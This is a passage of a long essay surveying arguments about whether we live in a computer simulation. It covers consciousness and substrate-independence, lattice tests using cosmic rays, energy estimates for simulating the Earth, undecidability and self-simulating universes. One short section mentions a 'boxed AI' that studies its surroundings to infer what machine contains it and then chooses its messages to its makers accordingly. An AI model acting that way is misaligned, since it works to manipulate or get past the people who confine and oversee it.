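A computed world can also have inhabitants who are not computed, like Moravec's brain in a vat. Chalmers calls them "biosims", and calls beings whose brains are part of the simulation "pure sims". One simulation can contain both. In *The Matrix*, according to Nautilus, Neo and Trinity are biosims, while Agent Smith and the Oracle are pure sims.

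Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out that Bostrom's argument mainly supports pure simulations, in which the people are simulated too, because these are probably easier to make in large numbers. His critic Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, agrees that they would take fewer resources. In *The Matrix*, machines farm people for electricity, but Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, objects that the machines would have to feed them. They would be using fuel to get electricity, when the hard part of the energy business is turning electricity into fuel. He also doubts that the usual discussions of virtual reality, which are modeled on vision, apply to a hot shower or a skateboard crash, where the sensations come from all over the body. Chalmers replies that a pure simulation avoids that difficulty, since it only has to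 simulate a warm brain in a hot shower.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers uses a story like Moravec's, in which electronic parts gradually replace a brain, to argue for substrate-independence. Suppose surgeons replace each neuron with a chip that responds to its neighbours just as the neuron did. The patient then behaves normally throughout and still says they enjoy the smell of coffee, whether or not they do.

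If silicon can't support experience, the patient's experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It would be strange if it vanished when one particular neuron was replaced, so presumably it faded. But halfway through, the patient would have only dim experiences, yet would think clearly and sincerely report that they were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the experience never faded.

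Godfrey-Smith attacks the premise that behaviour stays the same. Chips would change the timing of events in the brain, if only by a millisecond, which would change the patient's movements. As surgeons replaced more neurons, the changes would add up, so he sees no reason to think that experience would survive. Chalmers answers that the brain is noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired slightly later, and the result would still have been reasonable human behaviour. The chips need only be as precise as that noise allows, and the argument works as long as patients don't start reporting that their experiences are fading.

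That is a good answer about small errors in timing, but Godfrey-Smith has a more specific worry. He bets on a theory from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, in which experience depends on both the firing of individual neurons and slower electrical rhythms across large regions of the brain, each influencing the other. The rhythms come from ions moving through cell membranes. A chip that replaced a neuron but copied only its firing would not contribute to the rhythms, and after enough replacements there might be none left. Engineers could build chips that also produced the rhythms, but these would copy some of the brain's physics as well as its computation.

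Even if the argument from replacing neurons with chips works, it ends with a silicon brain that has one chip for each neuron. A program on an ordinary computer works differently, with a few processors updating a long list of numbers in memory. Godfrey-Smith holds that those numbers represent a brain's activity but aren't another instance of it. Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer do affect one another, in patterns that match those among the neurons at some level of abstraction. They disagree about which level matters for consciousness, and imagining neurons replaced with chips can't settle that.

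### What a simulation might leave out

In a well-known objection to conscious programs, the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food either, but a simulated calculator does add, because adding means getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by a suitable process. Searle's example shows that a simulation can lack a property of the thing it simulates, but to conclude that a simulated mind must lack consciousness, he needs a reason to think that consciousness is more like wetness than like adding.

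The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a reason. It ties consciousness to the causal power that the parts of a physical system have over one another. Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 paper by Findlay, Tononi and others, which argues that a computer could reproduce everything another system does without sharing its experience, because the computer's hardware has a different causal structure. Under the theory, the silicon brain at the end of Chalmers's story could therefore be conscious even if the same brain run as software was not. Simulators who wanted conscious subjects might have to build a physical network for each one, and those subjects would be closer to biosims than to programs.

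The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness may depend on what living tissue does. The relevant features might include metabolism, cell membranes and the way an organism keeps itself alive. A program can calculate how a cell would use energy, but the computer running it draws power from the mains and has no metabolism.

In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) suggest that brains may be analogue devices. A neuron's signals, which researchers once treated as all or nothing, can have different effects depending on their size, and neurons also influence one another through electric fields. Summers and Arvan compare the brain to a mercury thermometer, in which the mercury itself expands, whereas a digital simulation only computes how far it would expand. This difference alone doesn't threaten Bostrom's argument much,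 because a digital computer can track a continuous quantity with errors smaller than the noise in the brain. It matters more if panpsychism is true, meaning that experience, or some ingredient of it, is a basic property of matter, as mass and charge are. A computer might then have the wrong physical ingredients however accurate its numbers were. Summers and Arvan claim only that panpsychism is a serious enough possibility that Bostrom can't simply assume substrate-independence.

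They also consider whether simulators could use analogue computers. Existing ones work with only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency, while the particles in a brain have mass, spin and many other properties. If those properties matter to experience, the only way to build an analogue simulation of a brain might be to build a brain.

### The dispute in 2026

Kanai and Ma ask what a machine would have to share with a brain. In their terms, a machine *simulates* a brain if an observer can read its states as standing for the brain's states, as the numbers in a climate model stand for temperatures. It *implements* the brain's computation if its states change as the computation requires under every possible input, including those that never occur. It *realises* the computation if those states are also real divisions within the machine that affect what it does, rather than groupings an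 observer picked out with a clever code. It *duplicates* the brain if it also copies the biology.

On their view, a system has to realise the brain's organisation. A film of a brain doesn't, because interfering with one of the neurons on the screen would change nothing. The table of outputs doesn't either, because it has no y to reset. A running program might. Their main result is that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, a machine that realises the organisation of a conscious brain is conscious too. The proof takes a few lines, and they say that nearly all the content is in the premises. They also show that if a small change in organisation can make only a small change in experience, a nearly exact copy has nearly the same experience, even if its timing is off by a millisecond.

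The result gives a more exact meaning to Bostrom's phrase about copying the brain's computation in suitable detail, but it doesn't show that his assumption is true. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have proved that consciousness depends only on organisation, or that an ordinary digital computer could realise the organisation of a brain. They also have no rule for choosing a scale. A computer can have one organisation at the level of its transistors and another, coarser one at the level of its simulated neurons. According to integrated information theory, only the scale at which the system is most integrated matters for consciousness. If that is right, a simulation can have the right organisation at the level of its simulated neurons and still not be conscious.

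Kanai and Ma think their result shifts the burden of proof to anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious, who must name the structure it lacks and explain why that structure matters. Seth has named candidates, including metabolism, and it is fair to ask him why metabolism should matter to experience. But if he couldn't answer, that wouldn't make substrate-independence true. Godfrey-Smith gives no weight to arguments about the burden of proof, including the one that would help his own side.

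Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, take the opposite view. They imagine an AI that begs for its life and a premature baby who can't speak sharing one power socket, and ask which to unplug. They would unplug the AI, because in their view it is at best a "functional mimic". Their theory, biological idealism, treats experience as the basic stuff of reality and holds that a conscious subject always appears physically as a living body that maintains itself. They use "experience" for two things: how life feels at a given moment, and the continuous process of staying alive, which goes on even in dreamless sleep. They compare the feelings to waves and the process to the pool of water beneath them.

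Much of Bekkers and Ciaunica's conclusion follows from their definition of "consciousness" as the presence of the process of living, which a computer lacks. They answer the objection that a machine might have feelings without being alive by saying that such feelings would be so unlike ours that we would need another word for them. But Bostrom's argument would work just as well with the other word. If programs could feel what we feel, it wouldn't matter to his argument whether biologists classed them as alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica do accurately describe substrate-independence as a debatable hypothesis about the nature of mind, not a scientific finding, and nothing in Kanai and Ma's paper contradicts that.

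### Arguing backwards from consciousness

If no program can be conscious, then we, who are conscious, are not programs. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) argues along these lines. It calls substrate-independence the weakest assumption behind the idea of fake universes, and reasons that without it most simulated beings might not be conscious, so we are probably not simulated. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the computation required. If simulating consciousness takes a lot of computation and is useless to the simulators, they might fill their worlds with "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but feel nothing. Bostrom doubts that such beings would take much less computation to simulate, or that anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious.

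Denying that computers can be conscious does escape Bostrom's conclusion, by rejecting a premise that he states openly. If the denial is right, the number of simulated people with experiences is zero, however many simulations anybody runs. This adds a fourth possibility to Bostrom's three, "Conscious sims are impossible", which Chalmers lists among what he calls sim blockers. It rules out only pure sims, since a brain in a vat would be conscious on any of these theories. Summers and Arvan accept this but think that large numbers of brains in vats are unlikely. They say that people who enter virtual worlds mostly want magic and adventure, and that few would choose a life of routine and illness. That is a guess about the tastes of very remote descendants, and the resources needed to keep brains alive are a better reason to expect few of them.

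Whether the inference begs the question depends on why you think computers can't be conscious. Suppose your reason is that, in every case anyone has studied, experience accompanies ions crossing the membranes of living cells. If programs can be conscious, a neuroscientist inside an ancestor-simulation would find the same thing, because her instruments would detect simulated ions in simulated cells. The finding is equally likely whether or not we are simulated, so it isn't evidence either way. To use it, you have to assume that your brain is made of what it appears to be made of, which is the point in dispute. A general argument that computation can't produce experience would avoid this circularity, but such arguments are controversial.

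The inference does have one advantage over the externalist reply to Bostrom, which says that the hand or desk in front of you is evidence that a simulated person lacks. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers mentions the response that you can't know you have such evidence, since you were trying to find out whether there is an unsimulated desk in front of you. It is much harder to say that you can't know whether you are conscious.

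Most people are unsure whether programs can be conscious, and for them the inference lowers the odds that they are simulated but doesn't settle the question. In a universe with 99 humanlike programs for every biological person, 99 per cent of conscious people are simulated if the programs are conscious, and none are if they aren't. If you think both possibilities are equally likely, averaging the two figures gives a credence of 49.5 per cent that you are simulated.

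That calculation assumes that you are one of the conscious beings. You could instead treat yourself as a random pick from all hundred beings, conscious or not. You were then certain to be conscious if the programs are, but had only one chance in a hundred if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, finding that you are conscious raises your credence in conscious programs from 50 to 99 per cent and puts your credence in being simulated at about 98 per cent. The first method seems better, since no one could discover that they were one of the unconscious beings. It also fits Bostrom's indifference principle, which covers only observers with experiences. But "I am conscious" counts against being simulated only if you make the right comparison.

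Chalmers uses this kind of uncertainty against Godfrey-Smith. Even a sceptic, he says, should give at least 10 per cent credence to conscious humanlike sims being possible, and 10 per cent to unsimulated beings making a great many of them. If the two are independent, that leaves a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which is enough to take seriously. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts only the first figure. He calls it "extremely unlikely" that anybody would make billions of simulated people with experiences as detailed as hot showers and smoke inhalation, and he means much less likely than 1 per cent. Someone who gives conscious software a 10 per cent chance can give at most 10 per cent to being software themselves, but needs a different kind of reason, such as a view about the simulators' motives, to bring that figure near zero.

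### A boxed AI need not feel anything

The parable of the boxed AI doesn't depend on substrate-independence. Chalmers lists "Intelligent sims are impossible" separately from "Conscious sims are impossible", and only the first would undermine the parable. An AI that experienced nothing could still notice regularities in its surroundings, work out what sort of machine would produce them, and choose its messages accordingly. The AI's makers would have just as much reason to worry if Seth and Searle were right about consciousness. Consciousness does affect what they would owe the AI, since Chalmers holds that a being without consciousness has no moral status.

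For the same reason, better AI does little to support Bostrom's premise. It shows that programs can reason well, which Bekkers and Ciaunica could accept without changing their views about the baby and the socket.

An AI that had read enough philosophy might argue that computers can't be conscious, that it is conscious, and that it is therefore not a program. It would be wrong whatever the truth about consciousness, because at least one of the two premises must be false when a program uses them. Humans can rely on the argument only if they are not programs, and how convincing they find it can't show that they aren't.

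### Real tables

If the backward inference fails and we are simulated after all, our tables and bodies are still real, according to Chalmers. In his view, they are made of bits, and most of what simulated people believe is true.

Chalmers's argument starts from what words like "photon" refer to. Physicists identified photons by what they do, such as carrying light and knocking electrons out of metal, so a photon is whatever plays that role. In a simulation, a digital entity would play that role, so photons would exist and be digital. Learning this would be like learning that water is made of molecules. He thinks the same holds for physics in general. Physical theories describe a structure of causes and effects, and a simulation of our universe would have the same structure, so theories that are true outside the simulation would also be true inside it. A simulated person who believes there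 is a table in the kitchen, and that it will hold a cup, would be right. They would be wrong only about what underlies their world, for instance if they believed nobody had made it.

The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space, and that nothing in a computer's memory is arranged in space the way a kitchen appears to be. Chalmers grants that perception presents the world as laid out in a simple, absolute space, and that this would be false in a simulation. But relativity has already shown that it is false in the ordinary world, where it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Chalmers thinks ordinary beliefs about distance can also be true in a simulation.

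All this assumes a simulation that is large and accurate. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that ours might contain only one city, and that anyone who returns from a trip has false memories of it. Chalmers answers that detailed memories of San Francisco have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is a detailed simulation of San Francisco. Godfrey-Smith asks the more basic question of why we should trust our memories at all if hidden agents with unknown motives control them. Chalmers has shown that simulated people could have mostly true beliefs, but Godfrey-Smith wants a reason to think that our simulators would have allowed it.

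Chalmers's view also answers part of Birch's complaint that Bostrom trusts physics while doubting that he has hands. If Chalmers is right, Bostrom has hands whether or not he is simulated, and a simulated physicist's beliefs about computers are true of the computers in her world, though they may be false of the computer running the simulation.

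## What simulated people could learn about the machine

Many different computers can run the same program, so a simulated physicist could describe her world perfectly and still know nothing about the hardware running it. To learn about the hardware, she would need observations that depended on how the machine worked. For example, a crude method of calculation might produce errors that her instruments could detect. If simulating her world required more computation than some kinds of machine could perform, she could rule those machines out. A proof that no program could produce her world would rule out every ordinary computer.

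### A grid behind space

Physicists already simulate very small universes. The equations of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, are too hard to solve directly, so researchers calculate on a grid of points instead of in continuous space and time. These universes are a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton). In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people inside a much larger version might notice.

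Doubling the width of the space in such a simulation multiplies the computation by about 32, and halving the distance between grid points multiplies it by about 64, so simulators have a strong reason to keep the grid coarse. Beane and colleagues supposed that our simulators were beginners who used the known method that needs the least computation, a rigid cubic grid without the corrections that physicists now add to reduce its errors.

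On such a grid, a particle can have only so much energy. Particles with more momentum have shorter wavelengths, and a grid can't represent a wave shorter than twice the distance between its points. For a massless particle, with grid spacing b and momentum k₁, k₂ and k₃ along the three axes of the grid, the energy E follows from this equation, in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are both 1:

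sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

When the momentum is small, this equation is nearly the same as the ordinary rule, E² = k₁² + k₂² + k₃², which treats every direction alike. At high momentum, the energy also depends on the particle's direction. None of the terms on the right of the grid's equation can exceed 1. A particle moving along an edge of the grid's cubes has only one non-zero term, so its energy can't exceed about 1.8/b, while one moving along a cube's long diagonal has three and can reach about 2.6/b.

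People on the grid could therefore look for a ceiling on energy and for differences between directions. The best place to look is among cosmic rays, which are particles that reach the Earth from space and become very rare at energies around 10²⁰ electronvolts. Even without a grid, we would expect this decline, because protons with that much energy lose some of it by colliding with faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. But some particles do reach such energies, so any grid must be fine enough to allow them. Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. If it is close to that, the grid contributes to the decline, and the most energetic rays should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, the radiation limits the particles to energies too low for the pattern to be visible.

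They also looked at the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 2012 its measured magnetism differed slightly from the value theorists had calculated, and a simple grid would shift that value. To explain the whole difference, the grid's points would have to be about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres apart. The cosmic rays rule out a grid of this type as the explanation, because its points would be thousands of times farther apart than they allow.

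If astronomers mapped the arrival directions of many high-energy cosmic rays and found no cubic pattern, they would rule out a rigid cubic grid with a spacing near 10⁻²⁷ metres. Finer grids would remain possible. The spacing could be tens of millions of times smaller before it reached the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the usual picture of space to fail. Beane and colleagues also admit that only the very earliest simulators would be likely to leave out the corrections. These corrections hide most of the other effects, though a ceiling on energy would remain.

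A cubic pattern would not prove that anybody built the grid. Space might naturally have that structure, just as Chalmers's bits might have no machine running them. A field that pointed in the same direction throughout space would also make physics depend on direction, although there is no obvious reason why it would produce the symmetry of a cube.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues, by contrast, that the symmetries of physics count against the simulation hypothesis. As far as anyone can tell, the laws of physics are the same in every direction and for every observer in steady motion, and she says that a lattice of bits could not reproduce this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, agrees with her that the hypothesis explains nothing, but not that these symmetries count against it. He would blame it "for being unfalsifiable rather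 than for being falsified". The calculations by Beane and colleagues support him on this point. A lattice would break the symmetries, but even a grid a thousand times coarser than their limit would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by only about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to measure.

Beane and colleagues argue that if the simulators' resources are finite, the grid can't be infinitely fine, so in principle its inhabitants could always discover it. That is true if the grid covers all of space, an assumption Bostrom rejects.

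### Detail on demand

Bostrom thinks it would be absurdly wasteful to simulate the whole observable universe on a uniform grid. Computer games draw only what a player can see, and some generate new landscape as the player walks into it. He imagines a superintelligent AI doing this far better, using rough models of people's surroundings and adding detail when someone looks closely. Because the observers' brains are part of the program, the simulators could read them and see where a person was about to look before their eyes moved.

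If the machine made a mistake anyway, the simulators could edit the memories of whoever had seen it, or rerun that stretch of history from a saved state. Bostrom compares this with dreaming. Most dreamers notice nothing wrong, even though dreams are full of impossibilities and dreamers have years of waking experience. Someone who had known only a simulated world would be even easier to fool.

He extends this to laboratory work. When a physicist runs an experiment, the simulators don't have to compute every particle in the apparatus. They can make up plausible instrument readings and alter the data files if they need to. A search for a cubic pattern would then reveal only what the simulators chose to put in the data.

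For similar reasons, he gives little weight to reports of glitches. Hallucination, faulty memory, misunderstanding and fraud would produce such reports in a simulated world as well as an unsimulated one. He thinks ordinary human error is the best explanation of any particular report even if we are simulated, so the reports are about equally likely whether or not we are.

Filling in detail on demand takes extra work, because the details have to agree with one another. Two observatories may photograph the same galaxy, and a geologist may reopen a drawer of rock samples that someone else catalogued a century ago. The simulators must keep a record of everything that people might later compare, or be ready to change the memories of those who compare it. But that work grows with the number of observations people make rather than the number of atoms in the planet, most of which nobody will ever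 examine.

If simulators can fake any reading and erase any memory, their existence is compatible with every result a laboratory could report, so no experiment can count for or against the simulation hypothesis.

### What it would cost to compute the Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza asks how much energy the machine would need. He starts from the idea that information is physical. A computer has to store each bit in matter, and erasing a bit releases at least a small, known amount of heat. This minimum is lower when the computer is colder.

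To find the number of bits, he uses a limit discovered by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E, counting its mass as energy, can hold at most this much information:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The minimum energy to erase one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Multiplying this by the number of bits in the full description gives the energy needed to handle the description once, and dividing that by the object's energy, E, leaves 2πkTR/ħc. Vazza assumes that the computer is as cold as the radiation left over from the Big Bang, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, describing an object takes about 74 times its entire energy for every centimetre of its radius, which makes complete descriptions of large objects infeasible.

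He works through three cases. An erg, his unit of energy, is a ten-millionth of a joule.

| What the machine computes | Finest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy for one description (ergs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| The Earth in full | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

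Describing the visible universe would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy it contains, which is about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs. To describe the Earth alone, the simulators would have to convert about 140,000 suns entirely into energy, a mass Vazza compares with that of a globular star cluster. They would have to do this again for each step of the simulation. He also cites Anders Sandberg's design for a Jupiter-sized computer that could store about 10⁴⁷ bits. The full description of the Earth needs about 10²⁸ times as much storage.

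For the low-resolution case, he looks for the coarsest simulation that would still agree with what people have measured. The most energetic cosmic rays have the shortest wavelengths, but they stop in the atmosphere, so a simulator could use fine detail in the air and very little in the rock. Neutrinos hardly interact with matter and pass through the planet. IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, picks up some that entered on the far side. The most energetic neutrinos detected have about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. A simulation that moves them through the Earth needs at least that resolution throughout the planet.

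This brings the energy for one description down to what the Sun gives off in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. But the simulation would run very slowly. Light crosses 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the machine must update every bit more than 10³¹ times to simulate one second. Following calculations by the physicist Seth Lloyd, Vazza considers the fastest computer that physics seems to permit, a microscopic black hole. Depending on its temperature, it could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations on each bit per second. One simulated second would then take between 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million for the lower figure, but his own 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds equal 1.3 million years.) Dividing the work among many processors doesn't help, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly.

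To keep up with real time, the machine would need more power than it could get by converting all the stars in the visible universe into energy. If the simulators could handle neutrinos with longer time steps, and had to match only the shortest interval measured in a laboratory, about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, each simulated second would take minutes or hours to compute. Running in real time would still take power comparable to that of a quasar or of colliding galaxy clusters.

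Slowness alone doesn't make a simulation impossible. As Moravec pointed out, simulated people can't tell how fast their machine runs. But if each simulated second took 1.3 million years to compute, an 80-year life would take more than 200,000 times the present age of the universe, and it seems unlikely that anyone would wait that long.

### Two assumptions

Vazza concludes that nobody in a universe with our physics could be simulating ours. To test whether simulators with different physics could do it, he generates a million imaginary universes, varying the speed of light, the strength of gravity and four other constants at random over 20 orders of magnitude. He then looks for universes where the low-resolution Earth could run in real time on roughly the power of a nuclear reactor, adjusting both quantities for each universe. He finds many, though their constants are very different from ours,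 and he doesn't claim to know whether anything could live there. If the laws themselves were different, he thinks there would be nothing to calculate. A conscious creature in the video game *Pac-Man* would measure energy in Power Pellets and never suspect that gravity or a third dimension existed.

A simulated physicist could still use his figures to infer that her machine was in a universe with different physics from hers, if she were confident that it computed every part of the planet down to the scale of neutrinos. But she has no reason to be confident that the simulation is that detailed.

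Edge and Brown (2026) dispute the assumption that the machine computes every place to the same resolution. Their commentary, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, takes its title from the paper it answers. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post about the commentary, they point out that Bostrom's original paper already called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible". Bostrom required only that simulated people notice no irregularities, so the simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior.

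Vazza anticipated this reply and accepts that his figures don't apply to a simulation of a single mind that hallucinates its surroundings. But he says that if several people share a world, the simulators need a consistent model of it, and once those people do physics, the model quickly grows into his low-resolution Earth. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without arguing for it.

They are right about the neutrinos, because people have observed only flashes of light in the ice around IceCube's sensors. A program needs the resolution that Vazza calculates if it simulates every neutrino's path through the rock, but it could instead write plausible flashes into the detector's records. It would then have to keep those records consistent with the results of other experiments, which is a much smaller task.

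The two approaches give very different totals. By Bostrom's upper estimate for a human brain, simulating eight billion brains takes about 10²⁷ operations per second. Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² bit updates for each simulated second. A shared and consistent world presumably takes somewhat more computation than the brains alone, but nobody has shown that it takes anywhere near as much as Vazza's figure.

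Edge and Brown make a weaker point when they cite research by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second. That figure measures how quickly a person can make choices or type. A simulator has to carry out all the computation that goes on in the brain meanwhile, which the figure doesn't measure.

Another difficulty is that 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits is the most information a sphere of the Earth's size and energy could hold under any arrangement of its contents, and describing the Earth itself may take fewer. The Earth has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the figure allows about 10²⁵ bits per atom. Vazza accepts that a system's actual behaviour might take fewer bits to describe, and cites his earlier finding that fewer than 10¹⁸ are enough to capture the statistical development of the large-scale web of galaxies. He doubts that the savings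 could be large in an error-free simulation of everything at every scale, but Bostrom's simulators don't need that kind of simulation.

In April 2026, Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon to the commentary, standing by his result and joking that the two sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever. He apparently also wrote a follow-up in the same thread, saying that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

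Bostrom also argues that most simulated people would live in simulations that take shortcuts, even if the simulators' universe has much more powerful computers that could simulate ours in every detail. With the computing power needed for one fully detailed simulation, the simulators could run vastly more that take shortcuts. If that is right, anybody who suspects that they are simulated should expect shortcuts. Whether they should also expect to find any depends on how much of the computing power the simulators use to hide them.

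In 2017 the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin tried to show that classical computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some news reports presented this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom notes that the simulators might have quantum computers, and that even without them they could make our observations look right without simulating the underlying physics.

### A lower limit on the machine

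Simulated people could also set a lower bound on the computing power of the universe that simulates them, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Simulation Inferences*. The most promising evidence would come from their own computers, because some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Anyone can confirm by multiplication that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding those two factors takes longer, and for numbers with hundreds of digits it takes an enormous amount of work. If a simulated computer factorises a very large number that somebody picked freely, and people check the answer by hand, the work must have been done somewhere, so the machine running the world must have been capable of it.

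Birch would answer that simulators can make an observer believe a calculation is correct when it isn't. They could also arrange for the observer to "freely" pick a number whose factors they already knew. So the inference gives a minimum only if the simulators leave people's thoughts alone. With that condition, it is quite a good inference, and one of the few from which we can learn anything about the machine itself.

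The simulators may care about this minimum too, since their computers must also run any simulations that simulated people build. Bostrom suggests that simulators could limit the computing power of the people they simulate, or end a simulated civilisation shortly after it started to use too much, though the individuals in it might survive elsewhere. If they did either, then unless the base universe allows infinite computation, most civilisations would be simulated and would never run real simulations themselves.

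### True statements and running programs

The search for a grid and the estimates of the resources a simulation would need leave open whether a good enough computer could run our universe. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could, however powerful.

Faizal and colleagues begin with a hoped-for theory of quantum gravity, from which physicists would derive everything else, including space and time. They treat it as a formal system, meaning a language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deducing theorems. It must be consistent and able to express ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that any such system leaves some true statements unprovable and can't prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that it can't define truth for statements in its own language. Faizal and colleagues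 add a limit due to Gregory Chaitin, which they take to mean that the system can't decide any statement above a certain complexity. That overstates Chaitin's theorem, which is about proving that particular strings of symbols are complex. For example, a system can easily prove "S or not S", however complicated S is.

Next they claim that some of the unprovable truths are physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. Because the universe contains those facts, they say, it must rest on something beyond the formal system, which they call a truth predicate. It marks statements as true, including ones no algorithm could establish. A computer simulation follows an algorithm, so it could reproduce only the part of reality that the formal system covers. They conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

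They cite problems in physics that mathematicians have proved undecidable as evidence that nature goes beyond algorithms. For example, no algorithm can tell for every possible quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up. They also cite the argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no formal system proves.

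Redden (2025) says in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short reply he describes as a personal research project, that Faizal and colleagues confuse proving things about a process with carrying it out. His example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Patterns in this game can perform any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A cheap laptop can still run the game, because it can work out each step by counting every cell's neighbours, without knowing whether the pattern will settle down.

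Undecidability would rule out a simulation only if the universe solved an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Computer scientists call this hypercomputation, and Redden points out that nobody has found any in nature. This reply is correct, and it also holds for the example of quantum materials, because the theorem concerns materials of infinite size, and an algorithm can compute the energy levels of any finite piece to any desired accuracy.

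If physicists discovered hypercomputation, that would show that no ordinary computer was calculating our physics in full. But the simulators might live in a universe that also allows hypercomputation, and build machines that use it. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, rejects Penrose's view that uncomputable physics produces consciousness, but says that for the simulation hypothesis this is "not even the main point". If the simulators instead invent readings on demand, an ordinary program is always enough, because they need to supply only finitely many.

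### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert also applies theorems about computation to simulated universes, but he starts by defining what it means for one universe to simulate another. He uses two assumptions and doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either. The physical Church-Turing thesis is that a computer, given enough information about the present, could calculate the future value of anything we can measure. The reverse physical Church-Turing thesis is that a universe can contain a computer that can run any program and whose memory can always grow by another finite amount.

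Wolpert proves that one universe can simulate another if the simulated universe satisfies the physical thesis and the simulating universe satisfies the reverse thesis. This is what you would expect, since the simulated universe is then computable and the simulating universe contains a computer that can compute anything computable. More strangely, a universe that satisfies both theses can simulate itself, including the computer running the simulation.

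A simulated universe can contain the computer that runs it, although this seems to require an endless series of simulations inside simulations, which no finite program could hold. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved about programs that refer to themselves shows how to avoid storing all those copies. A simple case is a program that prints its own text. You can do the same in English with an instruction: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction, quotation marks included. The instruction contains only half of its own text, along with a recipe for producing the rest.

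Kleene's theorem is much more general. Let g be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, a program e and some data y. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that does exactly what g would do if you handed it e's own text:

output of e on y = g(e, y)

Let g be a procedure that takes a program e and a description y of the rest of the universe, and calculates the state of the universe some time later if it contains a computer running e. The physical thesis implies that g is computable. Kleene's theorem then implies that some program e calculates the future of a universe containing a computer running e itself, and the reverse thesis implies that the universe can contain that computer. Wolpert calls this result the self-simulation lemma.

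The simulation would run more slowly than the universe around it, so someone watching it would see their own world with a growing delay. Inside it, a simulated version of the same person would be watching a further simulation. Wolpert thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them is real, because the same laws and history apply to all of them.

The Santa Fe Institute's news release *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) describes some consequences. If another universe can simulate ours accurately, then under these assumptions ours may be able to simulate it in return, so calling one universe "higher" and the other "lower" may not mean much. Simulations within simulations also need not get weaker at each level, and an endless chain of them is mathematically consistent, which contradicts a common argument that the chain must stop somewhere.

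These conclusions concern what a computer with unlimited time and memory could compute. Wolpert sets aside whether the laws of our universe permit such a computer. By Vazza's figures, the visible universe couldn't store even one complete description of itself. Both can be right, because simulating our universe inside itself contradicts no theorem about computation but would take far more energy than we would have.

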